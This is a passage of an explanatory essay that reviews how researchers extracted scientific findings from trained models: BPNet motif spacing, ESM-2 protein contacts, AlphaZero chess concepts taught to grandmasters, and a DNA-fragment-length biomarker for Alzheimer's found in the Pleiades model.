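To study spacing, they generated 128 random sequences, put motif A in the middle of each and motif B at a chosen distance, and had BPNet predict the binding. They repeated this with only one of the motifs and with neither. If $h$ is the predicted height of the binding peak at A, the effect of B on A is

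$$\frac{h_{AB} - (h_B - h_\varnothing)}{h_A}$$

The subtraction removes the signal B produces at that spot on its own. Suppose the peak is 10 with A alone, 18 with both motifs, 3 with B alone and 1 with neither. The effect is $(18-(3-1))/10 = 1.6$, so B strengthens binding at A by 60%. Repeating this at distances up to 160 bases gives a curve of effect against distance for each pair of motifs. Comparisons this clean aren't possible in natural DNA, because two regions with different spacing usually differ in many other ways. Avsec and colleagues also replaced one motif of each pair in real genomic sequences with random bases, and the predictions showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

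According to these curves, a nearby Sox2 motif strengthens Nanog's binding, but a Nanog motif does not strengthen Sox2's. A motif that Oct4 and Sox2 share strengthens the binding of other factors from up to 150 bases away. The most striking result was that Nanog's binding rose and fell with a period of about 10.5 bases. The DNA helix makes a full turn every 10 to 11 bases, so motifs separated by multiples of that distance lie on the same side of the molecule.

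The rhythm had first appeared in scores that trace a prediction back through the network's layers to the bases responsible for it. The discovery therefore used BPNet's internals as well as its outputs, although computing the spacing curves requires only the outputs.

Five networks trained on different parts of the data reproduced the rhythm, which rules out an accident of a single training run. Nanog motifs in the mouse genome also tend to lie multiples of about 10.5 bases apart, but this is weaker evidence because BPNet's own scores helped to decide which sites counted as motifs. The binding measurements are more convincing, since Nanog bound more strongly on average where two motifs were at a preferred distance.

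Avsec and colleagues then tested some of the predictions on new data. They chose one region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other. For each change, they measured binding in three separately derived cell lines. Destroying the Sox2 motif abolished Sox2 binding at that site and weakened Nanog binding throughout the region. Destroying the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged but reduced Nanog binding nearby. BPNet had predicted all these effects. The original region lies on a chromosome used for training, but the edited sequences were new to the network.

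The experiment is good evidence that Sox2 helps Nanog and not the other way round, at least in that region. It is less direct evidence for the 10.5-base rule, because both edits destroyed a motif rather than changing the distance between motifs. Moving a motif by about five bases, to the opposite side of the helix, would test the rule directly.

Avsec and colleagues also analyzed the same data directly, using traditional programs that search for sequences that occur more often than chance would explain. The distances between the Nanog motifs located this way did not show the rhythm. A version of BPNet with a single convolutional layer did not detect it either. The A and T bases that contribute to the rhythm are not especially common around Nanog motifs, so a program that counts sequences is unlikely to detect them.

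Counting distances between motifs directly can also mislead, because a distance can be common without affecting binding. Of the most frequent 1% of distances, 83% came from the remains of ancient viruses. These viruses had copied themselves around the genome, and each copy repeated the same distances between motifs.

Once BPNet had located the motifs, however, the rhythm was visible in the raw measurements without further help from the network. The pattern was already in the data, and the network made it possible to find. A different direct method designed to look for periodic patterns might also have found it. BPNet recovered the rhythm from an older, coarser type of binding data as well, so the measurements didn't need to be so precise.

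Later studies have used BPNet more widely. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) applied it in the same line of mouse stem cells to find weakly binding motifs, and *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) applied it to a different group of factors. For *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a public database of binding motifs, researchers trained a BPNet model on each of many human data sets. They treated the motifs from these models as candidates and kept only those that test-tube experiments supported, which left motifs for 240 factors.

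### Contacts within a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, folded into a particular shape. Two amino acids that are far apart on the chain may touch in the folded protein. If a mutation replaces one of them with a bulkier amino acid, a second mutation that puts a smaller one in the other position may restore the fit. The two positions therefore tend to change together across a large family of related proteins. Researchers usually find contacts from sequences by aligning the family and fitting a linear model of which positions vary together.

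ESM-2 is a language model trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. It receives one sequence at a time, with no related sequences for comparison, yet it supports accurate predictions of protein structure. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues investigated how it does this in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024).

Their method queries every possible single mutation. For a sequence $x$, ESM-2 outputs a score $f_{j,b}(x)$ for each amino acid $b$ at each position $j$. Zhang and colleagues put amino acid $a$ at position $i$ and record how much every score changes:

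$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f_{j,b}(x \text{ with } a \text{ at } i) - f_{j,b}(x)$$

They then combine the changes that link positions $i$ and $j$ into one number:

$$c_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{i,a,j,b}^2}$$

After a correction for positions that respond strongly to everything, a high value indicates a likely contact. A protein with 300 amino acids has 5,700 single mutations, and the full table of changes has 36 million entries. The same procedure, applied to the linear model, returns exactly the numbers the model uses to link positions, so the two methods are directly comparable.

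Zhang and colleagues recovered contacts less accurately when they queried the model with small changes to the numerical code for an amino acid than with real mutations, which replace one amino acid with another. In a linear model, the size of the change would make no difference.

They tested the method on 1,431 proteins whose structures were already known from experiments. For each protein, they ranked the pairs of positions more than 24 places apart on the chain by how strongly they were linked, and kept the top pairs, half as many as the protein has amino acids. On average, 80% of the pairs from ESM-2 were true contacts, compared with 67% for the linear model. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that is about 120 correct pairs out of 150 with ESM-2 and 100 with the linear model.

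This is strong outside confirmation, but of facts that were already known. It shows that the queries can recover contacts, and someone could apply the same queries to proteins whose structure is unknown.

The comparison with the linear model tests direct analysis, though not on the same data. The linear model used only the protein's own family, while ESM-2 had learned from many families and could have picked up regularities that they share. ESM-2 also gives a value for combinations of amino acids that never occur in the family's alignment, for which the linear model has no data. Its advantage could come from the additional sequences, from a better way of generalising, or from both. Zhang and colleagues had selected proteins with more than 1,000 related sequences, which should favour the linear model if anything.

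A small predictor that uses ESM-2's attention matrices (internal numbers that control how much each position draws on every other) did better than either method, getting 87% of the pairs right. But its developers had trained it on known contacts, while the mutation queries used none, so the extra seven points may come from that training rather than from access to the internals.

ESM-2 gives someone who has only a single protein sequence new information about the statistics of related proteins, but for someone who has the sequence databases, it is a convenient summary of existing data. Its accuracy on a protein depends strongly on how many of that protein's relatives were in the training set, which would not be the case if the model had learned the physics of folding.

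Zhang and colleagues found further evidence against that possibility in 18 proteins that cells make by leaving out part of a longer one. One is a version of human myoglobin that lacks two helices. In the complete protein, these helices cover a water-repelling patch. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's activations, predicted that the rest of the protein would keep nearly the same shape without them, differing by an average of 0.81 ångströms (less than the width of an atom). That shape would expose the patch to water, so the shortened protein probably doesn't fold at all. AlphaFold2, which does receive aligned sequences, made the same mistake. Nobody has measured the structures of these 18 proteins, so the errors are only probable.

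To find out what the model had stored, the researchers hid all of a protein except two touching segments of 11 amino acids each. They then revealed more of the chain and checked when the contact reappeared in the output of the trained predictor, which ran faster than the mutation queries. For segments close together on the chain, revealing about 16 neighbours on each side restored half the contacts. Revealing neighbours was roughly three times as effective as revealing the same number of positions at random. The change was often abrupt. In one bacterial protein, a contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbours visible on each side and fully present with 14.

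Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 has learned which short stretches of sequence tend to pair up, and that it doesn't need to recognise the whole protein. A rough calculation supports the idea that the model stores compressed statistics. Recording the link between every pair of positions in all 20,000 or so known families would take about 261 billion numbers. If each position interacts with only about four others, 4 billion are enough, which is close to the number of parameters beyond which making ESM-2 larger improves it little.

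*Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) reports that mutation queries gave noisy results on language models of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and introduces a less noisy alternative. Using this alternative, the paper finds that memorisation affects the structure-prediction tests commonly used to compare these models, so a high score may partly reflect what a model has memorised.

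### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. Its users know the rules, but they don't have the games it played or the time to search through so many continuations. People had already learned ideas from AlphaZero by studying its games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues wanted to find ideas that people would not think to look for, so they started from AlphaZero's activations (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

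For a given position, AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the one it preferred and several that it judged worse. They then looked for a list of coefficients $v$, most of them zero, that gives the preferred line a score at least as high at every step:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They call each such list a concept, and other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of it.

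This produces a great many lists, and most are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues first filtered the concepts by testing whether another network could learn from the examples. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.

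The second filter was for novelty. The activations from AlphaZero's own games vary in more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one late layer). Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than those from grandmasters' games, which removed another 27.1%. A concept that passes this filter is unusual compared with a sample of human games, but some player may still have had the idea. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level and found that its early layers encode human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and its deeper ones with only 50% to 65%. This is consistent with strong networks organising chess differently from people, though it doesn't show that the difference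 contains anything people could use.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in a teaching experiment. Each one solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts, and then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

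| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts can hardly be below 0.3. The improvement would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a much narrower margin.

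One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. The players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

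A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. The scores therefore measure fidelity to the model, like the rate at which an extracted decision tree agrees with its network, and no independent check confirmed that the moves were best. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so its moves are usually good, but scoring the answers with an unrelated chess program would help show whether the players had improved at chess or only at imitating AlphaZero.

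The study also had no comparison group. Grandmasters who had just seen a dozen strange solutions might look for strange moves in the next set, whatever concept it illustrated. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level always look for such moves.

The experiments with networks as students included a control group that learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Students that learned from a concept's examples improved more than this group, both on the concept and on random positions. The selected examples may therefore simply be better training material, and the same could be true of the examples the grandmasters studied.

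The players saw only outputs, namely positions and AlphaZero's continuations. The activations were used just to group the positions. Another group of players could study positions chosen without the activations, such as those where a weaker version of AlphaZero prefers a different move. Schut and colleagues already used such disagreements to narrow their search for positions. If the second group improved as much as the first, reading the activations would have been unnecessary.

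### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains short fragments of DNA released by dying cells. Some come from the brain, so they might reveal Alzheimer's disease. Previous work had focused on methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that differs between cell types and changes in some diseases. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported a different signal, the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found it in a model built by the biotechnology company Prima Mente.

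*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA sequence and methylation from many cell types. This gave Pleiades far more data than a researcher would have with only the patients' blood samples. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations for 81 people from an Oxford study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The patients and the healthy participants were similar in age and sex, and their samples contained over 30 billion DNA fragments.

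Goodfire first probed the activations and accurately recovered both methylation and fragment length. Probes show what the activations encode but not whether the classifier uses it, so the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and calculated which latents most affected the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

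They then built a much simpler classifier that doesn't need Pleiades. For each of 354 stretches of the genome, they calculated seven statistics of fragment length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments. From these 2,478 candidates, they kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamples of the 81 people and combined them in a logistic regression. They tested it on 25 people from a separate study and did the same with features based on methylation and on the types of cell the fragments came from.

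| Features | AUC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and type of cell | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The separate group matters because the resamples all came from the same 81 people. With thousands of candidate features and so few people, some features will separate the patients from the others by chance, and a strong chance pattern would appear in most resamples. It would be unlikely to recur in people from another study, who also differed in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them and possibly in how laboratories had handled their blood.

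Even so, 25 people is a small sample. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and it overlaps widely with the intervals for methylation and cell type. The results suggest, but don't establish, that fragment length carries over better to new groups. In people with Parkinson's disease, the combined classifier had an AUC of 0.51, close to chance, so it doesn't seem to be detecting a general sign of brain disease.

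The poor result for cell type contrasts with an earlier description of the model. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente Unlocks Early Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model* emphasises the model's ability to trace fragments to brain and immune cells that help to predict Alzheimer's. Pleiades may extract more information about cell type than Goodfire's simple features do. All four cell types that the researchers included also contributed to the fragment-length classifier, because each stretch of the genome is characteristic of one of them.

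Goodfire cautions that the latents show what the classifier relies on, which may be an effect of the disease or something that happened to coincide with it in the samples. Only laboratory work could establish why Alzheimer's would change the length of DNA fragments.

Measuring fragment length doesn't require Pleiades. The 11 features come straight from the blood data, and the selection procedure used only those features and the recorded diagnoses. Researchers were already using fragment lengths to detect cancer, so someone could have tried them on Alzheimer's without a network. Pleiades helped because it narrowed the search to fragment length. Goodfire fairly describes this as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first, which is useful when there are so many possible signals. The methylation and cell-type classifiers show that two other obvious choices would have done worse on these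 25 people, but not how well a broad search through many kinds of feature, including fragment length, would have done.

It is also uncertain how much the suggestion depended on pretraining on 1.9 trillion tokens. Pleiades reads a fragment base by base, so length is a basic property of its input, and a network with random weights might preserve it too. Training the same classifier on a randomised version of Pleiades, much as Heap and colleagues did with language models, would show whether the pretraining was necessary. For the biomarker itself, it is more important to test a larger group of patients, and Goodfire says this work is under way.
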